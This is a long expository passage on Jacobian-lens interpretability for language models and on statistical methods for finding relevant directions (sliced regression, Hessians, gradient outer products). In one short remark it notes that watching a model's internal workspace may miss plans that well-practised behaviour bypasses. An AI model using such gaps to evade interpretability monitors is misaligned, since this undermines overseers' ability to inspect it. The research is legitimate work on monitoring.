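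Ostrow and colleagues used three states, whose keys had means of 0, 0.75 and 1, and the lens ranked them in the predicted order. But the trained network's context coherence for the first state was well above zero, so averaging cancelled less than it would in the ideal predictor. They suggest that transformers may be biased towards processing information in ways that don't depend on context. Their evidence comes only from toy tasks, but if large models share that bias, averaging loses less than the theory allows.

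### When the omission is intended

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian across prompts to isolate the model's general disposition to express a concept. They argue that the Jacobian on a single prompt mixes this disposition with how the model uses the concept in that prompt. Averaging suits their aim because a direction that stands for "spider" should make the word "spider" more likely wherever the text gives the model an occasion to say it.

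One of their experiments illustrates the difference between being able to say a word and being about to say it. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the lens direction for "lightning" to its activations on the user's message. The model reported lightning when its reply came to naming the thought, but the added vector did not make it say the word earlier.

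A model can use a concept even when the word for it doesn't appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with a fixed line width. When the model continued a passage, it broke lines at about the right column, although no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping the lens directions for counts in the forties with those for the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions. The same swap then changed the answer to 65.

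This result doesn't prove that positive and negative effects cancelled. The count may instead affect only the choice between a line break and another word, which would make the gradients of the number words small in every context. The consequence for someone monitoring a model is the same either way. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that watching the J-space would reveal every plan a model might carry out, because well-practised behaviour could bypass it.

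### Changing a model's answer with averaged directions

Moving an activation along a direction with a large average gradient should have a predictable effect. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping concepts. To replace "spider" with "ant", they computed the activation's coordinates along the two lens directions, exchanged them, and left the part at right angles to both unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider".

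They repeated this on 50 prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. After the swap, the model's top choice was the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly. This makes it unlikely that the direction for "ant" works only because it overlaps with the one for "6".

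The model can also use one direction to answer several questions. After a swap from France to China, it gave China's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. Most failures occurred where the original activation contained little of the concept's lens direction, and swaps of number words had the lowest success rate. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens directions for number words aren't the ones it uses for numbers.

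A further experiment started from directions that did not come from the lens. For each unspoken concept, Gurnee and colleagues took the mean activation over prompts that imply it and subtracted the mean over all concepts. They then split this vector into a J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping the J-space parts changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainders did so in 28%. When they also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, the rate for the remainders fell to 6%.

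Averaging therefore finds a small part of a concept's representation that accounts for most of its effect on these answers. But each test starts from a named concept and counts a trial as a success if a particular word becomes the top answer. This favours directions that consistently promote words. A direction whose effect changes sign with the context would rarely be among the candidates, so the tests can't show how many such directions there are.

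### Variants and stated limits

Gurnee and colleagues got qualitatively similar results from the lens when they averaged only over effects at the current position instead of later ones, held the model's attention patterns fixed while computing the Jacobians, or changed the number of prompts. For Sonnet 4.5, they end the Jacobian at the second-to-last layer. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that weights the response at each later position by a wave of a chosen frequency before averaging. In their toy task, these lenses recover responses that alternate from token to token. They can't recover responses that differ in sign between contexts. For those, Ostrow and colleagues suggest searching directly for directions with low context coherence.

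Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can only identify concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense to a reader, and the researchers don't know whether this comes from noise in the averaging or from content they fail to recognise.

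In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens returns mostly noise. This could mean that the model has not yet formed concepts it could express, or that the average Jacobian can't detect them so many layers before the output. To test whether the model itself changes, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country name with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries and measured the activations without the lens. In early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, where the lens starts to give meaningful words, they settled close to the activations for one country or the other. This suggests that the model does change at that depth, but the experiment doesn't rule out earlier content that the lens misses.

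### Independent checks

An outside researcher reviewed the work at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). The reviewer accepts that models store intermediate steps in a form the lens can partly read, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives. The reviewer recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour and other methods to confirm them.

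The review also explains why averaged Jacobians might work better than regression for this purpose. As the previous section noted, a regression also picks up whatever is correlated with a concept. In a language model, that can include conclusions the model reaches only in later layers, whereas a gradient measures only how slightly strengthening the concept would change the model's output. In Anthropic's comparison, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer from early layers on, while the Jacobian lens showed the intermediate step. The tuned lens isn't a least-squares fit, so this is only indirect evidence for the explanation.

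The reviewer and two colleagues repeated some experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, after fitting the lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on the model's answers about what it was thinking of, and the results on multilingual prompts and misspelt words were reproduced. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which the reviewer suggests may be due to errors or to Qwen being a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The questions may have been too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related.

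The review also notes that, in Anthropic's tests, 10 prompts worked almost as well as 1,000, and a single prompt worked fairly well. Even one prompt of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of positions to average over. The strong results from so few prompts suggest that the lens finds directions whose effects are similar across contexts, since a direction with mixed effects would need many prompts before its average stabilized.

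A self-described beginner found much worse results on GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019. The test used 60 held-out prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model itself predicted next. On GPT-2 small, a Jacobian lens fitted on 30 text sequences did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, and refitting it on 150 sequences made no difference. It also did worse at predicting tokens one to five positions ahead, where averaging over later positions should have helped. On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers.

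The code passed two checks. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed gradients matched direct perturbations of the network. Leaving the first 32 positions out of the average improved the typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still did far better. This suggests that a few positions with unusual activations can distort an average Jacobian, and the Qwen replication skipped its first four tokens for a similar reason.

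The GPT-2 result provides little evidence about whether the Jacobian lens reveals intermediate steps, because the experiment didn't test for them. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the lens agreed less with the model's next-token prediction than either older lens through most of the network. But on six sets of prompts where the model had to use a known, unspoken step, it recovered that step more often than both. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and even the medium version has only 355 million parameters. The failure on GPT-2 is therefore evidence against the Jacobian lens being a general improvement on the logit lens, but it doesn't show how the lens performs on reasoning in larger models.

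In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) examined more directly what cancels when Jacobians are averaged. They compared two looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times, with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer. They measured the size of each Jacobian on a scale where the identity matrix scores 1. In Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times, Jacobians for single prompts scored about 1.3 to 1.5 near the target layer, and the average Jacobian scored 1.24 one layer away. Over distances longer than one loop, the average Jacobian's score fell to between 0.13 and 0.3. Wang and Reid attribute the fall to responses that point in different directions on different prompts. A weaker response on every prompt would also shrink the average, so the cause can't be determined from its size alone.

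Some concepts survive this shrinkage. In Qwen, the average Jacobian across 39 layers scored 0.46, and its top token matched the model's final prediction only 2% of the time. But on a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", it carried the concept "Italy" to the target layer. Wang and Reid conclude that a small set of directions stays consistent across prompts while most of the response averages out. The overall size of an average Jacobian is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular concept can be read through it. In Ouro, both loops represented the concept, but it did not survive the step from one loop to the next, so a lens aimed at the final output did not detect it in earlier loops.

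They also tested whether multiplying the average Jacobians of two consecutive stretches of layers gives the average Jacobian across both. On a single prompt, the Jacobians multiply exactly by the chain rule, but the average of a product needn't equal the product of the averages. Suppose each stretch multiplies a projection by +1 in half the contexts and by −1 in the other half, and the two stretches always have the same sign. Each average is then zero, but the combined effect is +1 in every context. Whether an effect cancels therefore depends on the layer at which researchers measure it, and a direction that seems to have no effect on the next few layers can still have a steady effect on the output. In Qwen, the cosine similarity between the directly averaged matrix and the product of the two averages was between 0.69 and 0.95. In Huginn-0125, which repeats a four-layer core sixteen times,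 it was between 0.25 and 0.84.

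## Methods that use second moments, and the number of samples they need

When the response is symmetric, opposite slopes and opposite inputs cancel in an average, but the spread of the inputs still changes with the response. In the earlier example, the label is true when |x₂| > 1, and x₂ is standard normal. Both classes have mean zero, but x₂ has variance 2.53 when the label is true and 0.29 when it is false. An irrelevant coordinate has variance 1 in both classes, so comparing variances identifies x₂.

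Statisticians and neuroscientists developed three methods from this idea. All three end with a matrix whose eigenvectors are the candidate directions.

### Slicing the variance

In 1991 Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg proposed *sliced average variance estimation*. Like sliced inverse regression, it standardises the inputs and cuts the samples into slices by their response. It then computes the covariance matrix of the inputs in each slice, rather than only their mean. If slice s holds a share wₛ of the samples and has covariance matrix Cₛ, the method forms

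M = w₁(I − C₁)² + w₂(I − C₂)² + …

and keeps the eigenvectors with clearly non-zero eigenvalues. Along an irrelevant direction the variance is 1 in every slice, so the eigenvalue is zero. A large eigenvalue means that in some slices the inputs are unusually spread out, or unusually concentrated, along that eigenvector.

The formula squares the deviations in variance because they would otherwise cancel. For the label |x₂| > 1, the true class has 32% of the samples and an excess variance of 1.53, and the false class has 68% of the samples and a deficit of 0.71. The average of these deviations, weighted by class size, is zero, while the weighted average of their squares is 1.08.

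The method needs the linearity condition from sliced inverse regression and a *constant covariance condition*, which requires that the covariance of the inputs, given the relevant projections, doesn't depend on the values of those projections. Normal inputs satisfy both, but not all elliptical distributions do, contrary to what Glaws and colleagues write. Suppose that two inputs are uniform on a disc of radius 2, which gives each variance 1, and that f = x₁. Given x₁, x₂ is uniform on a chord of the disc, so its variance is (4 − x₁²)/3, which shrinks as x₁ nears the edge. With fine slices, M then has an entry of 1/9 for x₂, although f doesn't depend on x₂.

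### The average Hessian

The second method uses Stein's lemma twice. For a standard normal z,

E[(z² − 1)f(z)] = E[z · z f(z)] − E[f(z)] = E[f(z) + z f′(z)] − E[f(z)] = E[z f′(z)] = E[f″(z)].

In several dimensions, the same steps give E[f(x)(xxᵀ − I)] = E[H(x)], where H is the Hessian of f. We can therefore estimate the average curvature of f from inputs and responses alone. Ker-Chau Li introduced *principal Hessian directions* in 1992, a method that keeps the eigenvectors of E[H(x)] whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Each eigenvalue is the average curvature of f along its eigenvector.

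The identity requires normally distributed inputs, but the linearity and constant covariance conditions are enough to keep the eigenvectors inside the central subspace. If the inputs are correlated, the matrix needs a factor of Σ⁻¹ on each side. Prendergast and Garnham recommend replacing the response with its residual from a linear regression. This leaves the true matrix unchanged, because a linear function has no curvature, but it often reduces the noise in the estimate.

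Sliced inverse regression finds nothing for the product x₁x₂. The Hessian of this function has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are +1 along (1, 1) and −1 along (1, −1), so the Hessian method recovers the whole plane.

### Spike-triggered covariance

Neuroscientists compute the covariance of the stimuli that came just before spikes and compare it with the covariance of all stimuli. If f(x) is the probability of a spike, a is the spike-triggered average and the stimuli are standard normal, then

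Cov(x | spike) = I + E[H(x)]/E[f(x)] − aaᵀ.

So this matrix contains the same average Hessian, rescaled, minus a term for the spike-triggered average. Directions that don't affect the neuron have eigenvalue 1. An eigenvalue above 1 means the neuron tends to fire when the stimulus is far from average, on either side, along that eigenvector. An eigenvalue below 1 usually means that such stimuli suppress it.

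The last term makes the word "usually" necessary. If a neuron fires whenever z > 0, the variance of z before spikes is only 0.36, although nothing suppresses the neuron. If the firing rate is proportional to eᶻ, z before spikes is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, so the direction shows up in the spike-triggered average but not in the covariance.

Noise also spreads the eigenvalues. With 100 stimulus dimensions and 10,000 spikes, the eigenvalues of irrelevant directions range from about 0.81 to 1.21 by chance. With only 1,000 spikes, they range from about 0.47 to 1.73. Experimenters can find the chance range for their own data by shifting the spike times relative to the stimuli and repeating the analysis.

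### A quadratic test, and cells that ignore sign

Glaws and colleagues compared slicing means with slicing variances on the function f(x) = (b·x)², where b is a fixed vector and x contains ten independent standard normal inputs. Sliced inverse regression gave eigenvalues that were all close to zero, and plotting the response against the projection on its leading eigenvector showed no relationship. Sliced average variance estimation gave one large eigenvalue, with a clear gap between it and the small ones, and the same plot for its leading eigenvector showed the parabola. The response had no noise, so sliced inverse regression failed only because of the function's symmetry.

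Once a second-moment method has found a direction along which the response is symmetric, ordinary regression can improve the estimate. Prendergast and Garnham multiplied each centred input by the sign of its projection on the estimated direction, then ran least squares on the results. The multiplication folds the negative half of the data onto the positive half, where the response rises or falls overall instead of doing both. For the cosine response with twenty inputs and 100 samples, the average squared correlation with the true projection was 0.792 using principal Hessian directions alone, 0.948 after folding once, and 0.988 after repeating the procedure with each new estimate. With 50 samples, repeated folding raised it from 0.456 to only 0.643.

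Real data also contain symmetric effects. Li's 1992 paper analysed 330 observations of atmospheric ozone with eight predictors, including wind speed and humidity. Regression and sliced inverse regression gave nearly the same direction, and the method of principal Hessian directions gave another with a symmetric effect. Prendergast and Garnham later fitted a model with two such directions and their squares, which explained about 75% of the variance in the square root of the ozone level.

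The best-known biological case is the complex cell of the visual cortex. A *simple cell* responds to a bright bar at a particular position but not to a dark bar at the same position, whereas a complex cell responds to both. The standard model of a complex cell applies two filters to the image, with the same striped pattern shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and adds the squares of their outputs. The model's spike-triggered average is zero, while its spike-triggered covariance has two eigenvalues above 1. If the two eigenvalues are equal, the data determine only the plane that the filters span, because rotating the pair within that plane doesn't change the response.

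Touryan, Lau and Dan (2002) recorded from complex cells in cats viewing random patterns of bars. For each cell, their covariance analysis separated a few relevant patterns from many irrelevant ones. When they then showed these patterns individually, each relevant pattern drove the cell, while an irrelevant one had little or no effect. But irrelevant patterns weakened the response to relevant ones when the two were shown together. A direction can therefore affect the response in combination with others even if its eigenvalue doesn't stand out. The analysis may have missed the suppression because it was spread over so many directions that none stood out.

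Rust, Schwartz, Movshon and Simoncelli (2005) analyzed both the mean and the covariance of the stimuli that preceded spikes in macaque neurons. They found that modeling either simple or complex cells required more filters than the one or two in standard models, and that many of the additional filters were suppressive.

### What second moments miss

Second derivatives can average to zero, just as gradients can. In the running example, the only non-zero second derivatives are 2 for x₂ with itself, x₅ for the pair x₃ and x₄, x₄ for the pair x₃ and x₅, and x₃ for the pair x₄ and x₅. The last three have mean zero, so the only non-zero entry in the average Hessian is the 2 for x₂, and principal Hessian directions find only x₂. They miss the linear term because its second derivatives are zero, and the triple product because its second derivatives average to zero.

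Principal Hessian directions miss any purely odd link, since its second derivative is also odd. Prendergast and Garnham demonstrated this with a response that was the sum of the sine of one projection, the cosine of another, and noise. They measured how well each method recovered the plane spanned by the two directions, using two correlations that both equal 1 for a perfect estimate. The table gives the smaller correlation, averaged over 10,000 runs.

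| Method | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sliced inverse regression | 0.277 | 0.615 |
| Principal Hessian directions | 0.410 | 0.431 |
| Least squares, then principal Hessian directions for what remains | 0.678 | 0.965 |

More data hardly helped principal Hessian directions, because the sine contributes nothing to the average Hessian. Sliced inverse regression improved with more data, because the two true directions overlap and the response isn't exactly symmetric. Applying a first-order method and a second-order method one after the other solved the problem.

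With unlimited data, sliced average variance estimation finds every direction that sliced inverse regression finds, because if the slice means differ along a direction, the variance within slices must be below 1 on average. But it is less sensitive to weak monotone effects. Suppose that a projection and the response are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Sliced inverse regression gives an eigenvalue of ρ². The variance within a slice is 1 − ρ², and sliced average variance estimation squares its difference from 1, which gives ρ⁴. At ρ = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.25 and about 0.06.

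Estimating a covariance matrix in every slice also takes more data than estimating a mean. Prendergast and Garnham simulated the symmetric response 1/|β·x| with twenty inputs. Slicing the variance reached a squared correlation of only 0.174 with 100 samples and 0.585 with 200, even though the symmetry should favour this method.

*Directional regression*, which Bing Li and Shaoli Wang published in 2007, combines the two kinds of slicing. It takes pairs of inputs from two slices and averages the outer product of their difference, (x − x′)(x − x′)ᵀ. For irrelevant directions this average is 2I. It differs from 2I if the slices have different means or unusual variances. *On expectile-assisted inverse regression estimation for sufficient dimension reduction* (Soale and Dong, 2019) compared the methods on test functions from Li and Wang's paper, each with two relevant directions. The table gives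 the average error over 100 repetitions with 20 normal inputs and 500 samples.

| Links | Slicing the mean | Slicing the variance | Directional regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symmetric, one monotone | 1.845 | 1.114 | 0.245 |
| Two monotone | 1.564 | 1.796 | 1.710 |
| Two symmetric | 3.594 | 0.451 | 0.443 |

Soale and Dong define the error as a distance between the true and estimated planes that can't exceed 2, so values such as 3.594 must be squared distances, which run from 0 to 4. A random plane has an average squared distance of 3.6, so slicing the mean did no better than chance with two symmetric links. If one direction is estimated perfectly and the other is random, the squared distance is about 1.9, close to the result for slicing the mean with one symmetric link.

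The evidence that slicing the variance fails on monotone links is weaker. With two monotone links, it did significantly worse than slicing the mean, but all three methods essentially found one direction and little of the other. The links were sines over a range where they are almost straight, so their sum is close to a function of a single projection. In a smaller test with 6 inputs and 100 samples, the errors were 1.521 and 1.565, a difference within the sampling error. Directional regression is clearly the best of the three for mixed links, but it didn't beat slicing the mean when both links were monotone.

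For some responses, every method in the table fails. Glaws and colleagues constructed a bullseye, a function of two normal inputs that takes one value in a ring around the origin and another everywhere else. If the ring runs from radius 1 to about 1.87, the inputs have mean zero and covariance I given either value of the response. Slicing the variance then returns zero, although the response depends on both inputs. An exact failure like this requires carefully chosen radii, but it proves that methods based on second moments can miss directions the response depends on.

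### The lowest degree at which a direction appears

*Hermite polynomials* show how these failures fit together. The first four are

z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

For a standard normal z, the Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, and any reasonable link h is a constant plus a weighted sum of them. Repeating the Stein argument k times shows that the mean of the product of h(z) and the degree-k polynomial equals the mean of the kth derivative of h. Average gradients therefore measure the degree-one part of the link, and average Hessians measure the degree-two part. The link z³ − 3z is the degree-three Hermite polynomial, so it is uncorrelated with those of degrees one and two, and both averages are zero.

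The *information exponent* is the lowest degree, starting from one, at which the link has a non-zero part. It is 1 for a line, 2 for a square and 3 for z³ − 3z. Bruna and Hsu explain why it determines how much data a gradient method needs. Suppose we fit a direction in d dimensions by gradient ascent from a random guess. The guess's correlation m with the true direction is about 1/√d, or 1/64 when d = 4,096. If the information exponent is k, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹, which is tiny at the start if k is large. The noise from n samples is about √(d/n), so the useful part exceeds the noise once n is larger than about dᵏ.

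Online gradient descent, which uses each sample once, reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of d when k is at least 3. Smoothing the objective before optimizing it lowers the number to about d to the power k/2, and no method in a broad class based on correlations with the response can achieve a smaller exponent.

| Information exponent | Example | Online gradient descent | Best correlation method | Best method at d = 4,096 |
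|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | d | d | 4,096 |
| 2 | z² | d log d | d | 4,096 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | d^1.5 | 262,144 |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | d² | 16.8 million |

These rates leave out constant factors that depend on the link, and the constants can matter more than the exponent. For example, the nearly symmetric response (x + 0.1)² has information exponent 1 because its average slope is 0.2, but its average curvature is 2. By the same three-standard-error test as before, detecting the effect of x from labelled data takes about 2,300 samples with the first-order average and about 130 with the second-order average.

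The high powers of d arise because the methods must run efficiently. With unlimited computing time, one could try a fine grid of all possible subspaces and keep the one that fits best. For r relevant directions and an error of ε, this needs a number of samples proportional to dr/ε², whatever the information exponent.

### Transforming the response

An efficient method can also avoid the high powers by replacing f with T(f), for some function T, before averaging. For example, cutting the response z³ − 3z at 2, as in sliced inverse regression, turns it into a threshold on z, which lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1.

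The *generative exponent* is the lowest information exponent achievable by transforming the response. For the square it stays at 2, because every function of z² is even. Bruna and Hsu report that about d to the power k/2 samples are necessary and sufficient when the generative exponent k is at least 2. The lower bound covers two wide classes of algorithms, which include gradient descent and methods based on moments.

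Chen and Meka showed in 2020 that an efficient algorithm can recover the relevant directions of any noise-free polynomial from a number of samples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. By contrast, methods that correlate the raw response with the inputs need about d⁵ samples for a Hermite polynomial of degree 10.

The triple product in the running example shows how the improvement arises. Let z = x₃x₄x₅. The sign of z says nothing about x₃ unless we also know the signs of x₄ and x₅, but a large |z| makes a large |x₃| more likely. Squaring the response keeps only its size:

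E[z²(x₃² − 1)] = E[x₃⁴ − x₃²] · E[x₄²] · E[x₅²] = 3 − 1 = 2.

Squaring also works on the whole function. The average Hessian of f² is diagonal, with entries 2, 12, 2, 2 and 2 for the first five coordinates and zero for the other five. Principal Hessian directions therefore recover the full central subspace from f², although they find only x₂ from f.

The result also implies that slicing the variance would find all five directions with enough data. If the variance of x₃ were the same in every slice, however fine, no transformation of f could give a non-zero average with x₃² − 1. Slicing the variance in effect tests every transformation at once, just as slicing the mean does for first-order averages.

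Detecting x₃ this way at three standard errors takes about 2,700 samples of f², whereas detecting x₂ takes about 180 samples of f. The number is larger for x₃ because f² occasionally takes enormous values. Milder transformations than squaring can help when some responses are extreme. For 1/|β·x|, which is very large when β·x is near zero, Prendergast and Garnham got very poor results from principal Hessian directions until they replaced each response with its rank. The squared correlation then reached 0.801 with 100 samples.

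Transforming the response can also destroy information. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery II* (Glaws, Constantine and Cook, 2018) gives the example of a response that is normally distributed around zero, with a variance that depends on the inputs. The response is positive half the time for every input, so splitting it into a negative and a positive slice loses every direction, although squaring it would reveal them.

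### Several directions, and parity

When a response depends on several directions, finding some of them can make the others easier to find. Consider x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The last term alone has information exponent 3. But in the full sum, regression finds x₁, and for any fixed x₁, x₂ has a linear effect on the response. Once x₁ and x₂ are known, the effect of x₃ is linear too. Bruna and Hsu call such functions *staircases* because each step adds only one new coordinate.

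Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, combined stepwise recovery with transformations of the response. Their algorithm finds the directions that appear at the lowest degree under any transformation, treats the projections onto them as part of the response, and repeats until no relevant directions remain. The *generative leap exponent* k is the highest degree needed at any step. For normal inputs and a fixed number of relevant directions, they proved that the algorithm succeeds without knowing the link, using about d samples if k is 1 or 2 and about d to the power k/2 if k is larger. They also proved a matching lower bound for algorithms based on low-degree polynomials.

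In the running example, a method that correlates the raw response with the inputs needs degree 1 to find x₁, degree 2 for x₂ and degree 3 for the triple product, so the number of samples it needs grows as d^1.5. If the method can transform the response first, it finds x₁ at degree 1 and the other four coordinates at degree 2, and the number of samples grows only in proportion to d. Damian and colleagues found that, with such transformations, the required degree is at most 2 for every polynomial.

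The hard case is *parity*, in which the response is the sign of a product of inputs. An example is y = sign(x₃x₄x₅) with normal inputs. Because y has only two values, any transformation just rescales and shifts it, so transforming it can't help. The lowest-degree polynomial that correlates with y is x₃x₄x₅, which has degree 3. For a parity of r inputs, the degree is r, and the number of samples needed grows as d^(r/2) for r ≥ 2.

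If the inputs are +1 or −1, the product x₃x₄x₅ is a parity. Its square is always 1, so squaring it doesn't help find the relevant inputs. Any two of the three inputs are statistically independent of the product, so a method must consider all three together to detect any effect. Among 4,096 inputs there are about 11 billion sets of three. A well-known shortcut works when there is no noise. Each sample then gives a linear equation modulo 2, and solving about d such equations identifies the relevant inputs. A small share of wrong labels breaks this method, and it doesn't contradict the lower bounds because it lies outside the classes of algorithms they cover.

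The difference between a product and its sign matters in practice for neural networks. A researcher who records only whether a model answered yes or no can't gain anything by transforming that response, because it has only two values. The model's scores for the two answers are usually available too, and the size of the gap between them can reveal directions that the answer alone doesn't.

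## Outer products of gradients

Slopes of opposite sign cancel when we average them, but their squares don't. The *average gradient outer product*, or AGOP, applies this to every direction at once. It is the matrix

M = E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ],

whose entry in row i and column j is the mean product of the slopes along xᵢ and xⱼ. For any direction v, vᵀMv = E[(v·∇f(x))²], which is the mean squared slope of f along v. A large eigenvalue therefore means that f is steep along that eigenvector, whether it rises or falls.

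If g is the average gradient, then M = ggᵀ + Cov(∇f). Averaging the gradient keeps only ggᵀ and drops the covariance term, which describes how the gradient changes from one input to another. A purely symmetric response appears only in the covariance term. When f has several outputs, M is the mean of JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian.

### Why the AGOP finds every relevant direction

Suppose that f(x) = h(Ux), where h has continuous derivatives, and that the inputs have a positive density on a convex region. Then the range of M, the span of its eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, equals the central subspace.

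To prove this, first take a direction w at right angles to the central subspace. Every gradient is a linear combination of the rows of U, so w·∇f(x) = 0 at every input x, and therefore Mw = 0.

If Mv = 0 for some direction v, then the mean squared slope along v, which is vᵀMv, is also zero. Squares are never negative, so the slope along v is zero at almost every input, and by continuity it is zero throughout the region. So f doesn't change along v, and v is at right angles to the central subspace. M therefore sends a direction to zero exactly when f doesn't change along it. Because M is symmetric, its range is everything at right angles to those directions, which is the central subspace.

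In the running example, the gradient's non-zero entries are 1, 2x₂, x₄x₅, x₃x₅ and x₃x₄, and their squares have means 1, 4, 1, 1 and 1. The product of any two different entries contains some variable to an odd power, so its mean is zero. M is therefore diagonal, with entries 1, 4, 1, 1, 1 and then five zeros, and it recovers all five directions. The average gradient recovers only x₁, and the average Hessian only x₂.

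The AGOP also works on the bullseye, where slice means and slice variances both fail, if we smooth the edges of its ring. The gradient then points towards or away from the centre, equally often at every angle, so M is a positive multiple of the identity matrix.

With standard normal inputs, the eigenvalues add up to the sum of degree times variance over the Hermite components of f, so they are not shares of the variance. The linear term contributes 1 × 1, the square 2 × 2 and the triple product 3 × 1, which gives 8. The triple product thus accounts for three eighths of this sum but only a quarter of the variance. Since the degree is at least one, dropping some directions never loses more variance than the sum of their eigenvalues. A direction with a small eigenvalue is therefore safe to ignore, but one with a large eigenvalue may still matter little.

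### Slopes from data and slopes from the network

Statisticians first used this matrix on data sets with inputs and responses but no formula to differentiate. In 2002 Yingcun Xia and colleagues proposed the *outer product of gradients* estimator. At each sample, it fits a plane to the responses by least squares, giving nearby samples the most weight, and takes the plane's slopes as the gradient. It then averages the outer products of these gradients and keeps the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix.

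Estimating gradients by fitting planes to neighbouring samples is difficult because close neighbours are rare. With ten standard normal inputs, two random samples lie within a distance of 1 of each other only about once in 150,000 pairs. A plane in ten dimensions has eleven coefficients, so fitting one requires eleven neighbours, and finding that many for a typical sample takes about 1.7 million samples. Zhu and colleagues note that estimating gradients this way in high dimensions is typically no easier than estimating the whole function. In 2001, Marian Hristache and colleagues proposed a partial remedy. After a first estimate, their method stretches the neighbourhoods along the directions in which the response seems flat, so that each contains more samples, and then repeats the estimate.

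Engineers, by contrast, often use simulations that they can run only a few times. Simulating the airflow over a wing can take hours, but the program can often compute derivatives along with the result. In the 2010s Paul Constantine and colleagues developed the method of *active subspaces* for such cases. It averages the outer products of the simulation's gradients and keeps the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix whose eigenvalues lie above a large gap. Engineers can then fit a faster approximation to the simulation in those few directions.

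A neural network resembles the simulation in that one backward pass, the computation used to find gradients in training, returns the slopes along all 4,096 coordinates of an activation in Llama-2-7B without needing neighbours. In the running example, the gradients at five random inputs are linearly independent with probability one, so five backward passes recover the central subspace exactly. By contrast, detecting x₃ alone from labelled data took about 2,700 samples in the earlier calculation. The information exponent, which determines how much labelled data many methods need, doesn't matter here because individual gradients don't cancel.

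Ranking the directions takes more gradients than finding their span, because the eigenvalues are averages. The entry for x₂ is the mean of 4x₂², and estimating it to within about 10% takes 200 inputs.

### Recursive feature machines

If f is a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, rather than an output of the network, it can't be differentiated directly. One can instead train a predictor of the property and differentiate the predictor. *Recursive feature machines* (RFMs), which Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2024, do this repeatedly. The idea came from the observation that in trained networks, if W is a layer's weight matrix, WᵀW resembles the AGOP of the network with respect to that layer's input.

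An RFM usually uses *kernel ridge regression*, which predicts the response at a new input from a weighted sum over the training examples. The weights depend on a similarity score, the kernel, and a penalty keeps the fit from becoming too extreme. A common choice is the Laplace kernel,

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L),

where L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and M sets how much each direction counts towards the distance. The method starts with M equal to the identity matrix and repeats three steps:

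1. Fit the kernel predictor to the labelled examples.
2. Compute the predictor's gradient at every training input and average the outer products.
3. Use the resulting AGOP as the new M.

After an update, differences along steep directions count more and differences along flat ones count less. If the predictor had learned the running example perfectly, the new M would be diagonal with entries 1, 4, 1, 1, 1 and five zeros. Two inputs that differ only in x₆ to x₁₀ would count as identical, and the next fit would use five dimensions instead of ten. This is much the same idea as stretching the neighbourhoods.

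Repeating these steps can also reinforce a mistake. If the first fit is flat along a relevant direction, the update shrinks that direction, and later fits may never recover it. Zhu and colleagues guard against this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to the AGOP before each update.

### Recovering directions before predicting well

The first predictor is often poor, so it isn't obvious that its gradients are worth using. In May 2026 Zhu and colleagues proved that they can be. Their theorem has these conditions:

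- The inputs are d independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the labels may contain normally distributed noise.
- The link h is a polynomial, and its degree and the number of relevant directions, r, stay fixed as d grows.
- The kernel depends on the dot product of two inputs and meets mild smoothness and positivity conditions, as exponential kernels do.
- The number of samples is n = d^(p+δ), where p is a whole number and δ lies between 0 and 1.
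- The part of h with degree at most p already varies along all r directions.
- No single input carries too much of the central subspace.

As d grows, the span of the top r eigenvectors of the fitted predictor's AGOP converges to the central subspace. But the predictor learns only the part of the function with degree at most p, so its prediction error can remain large.

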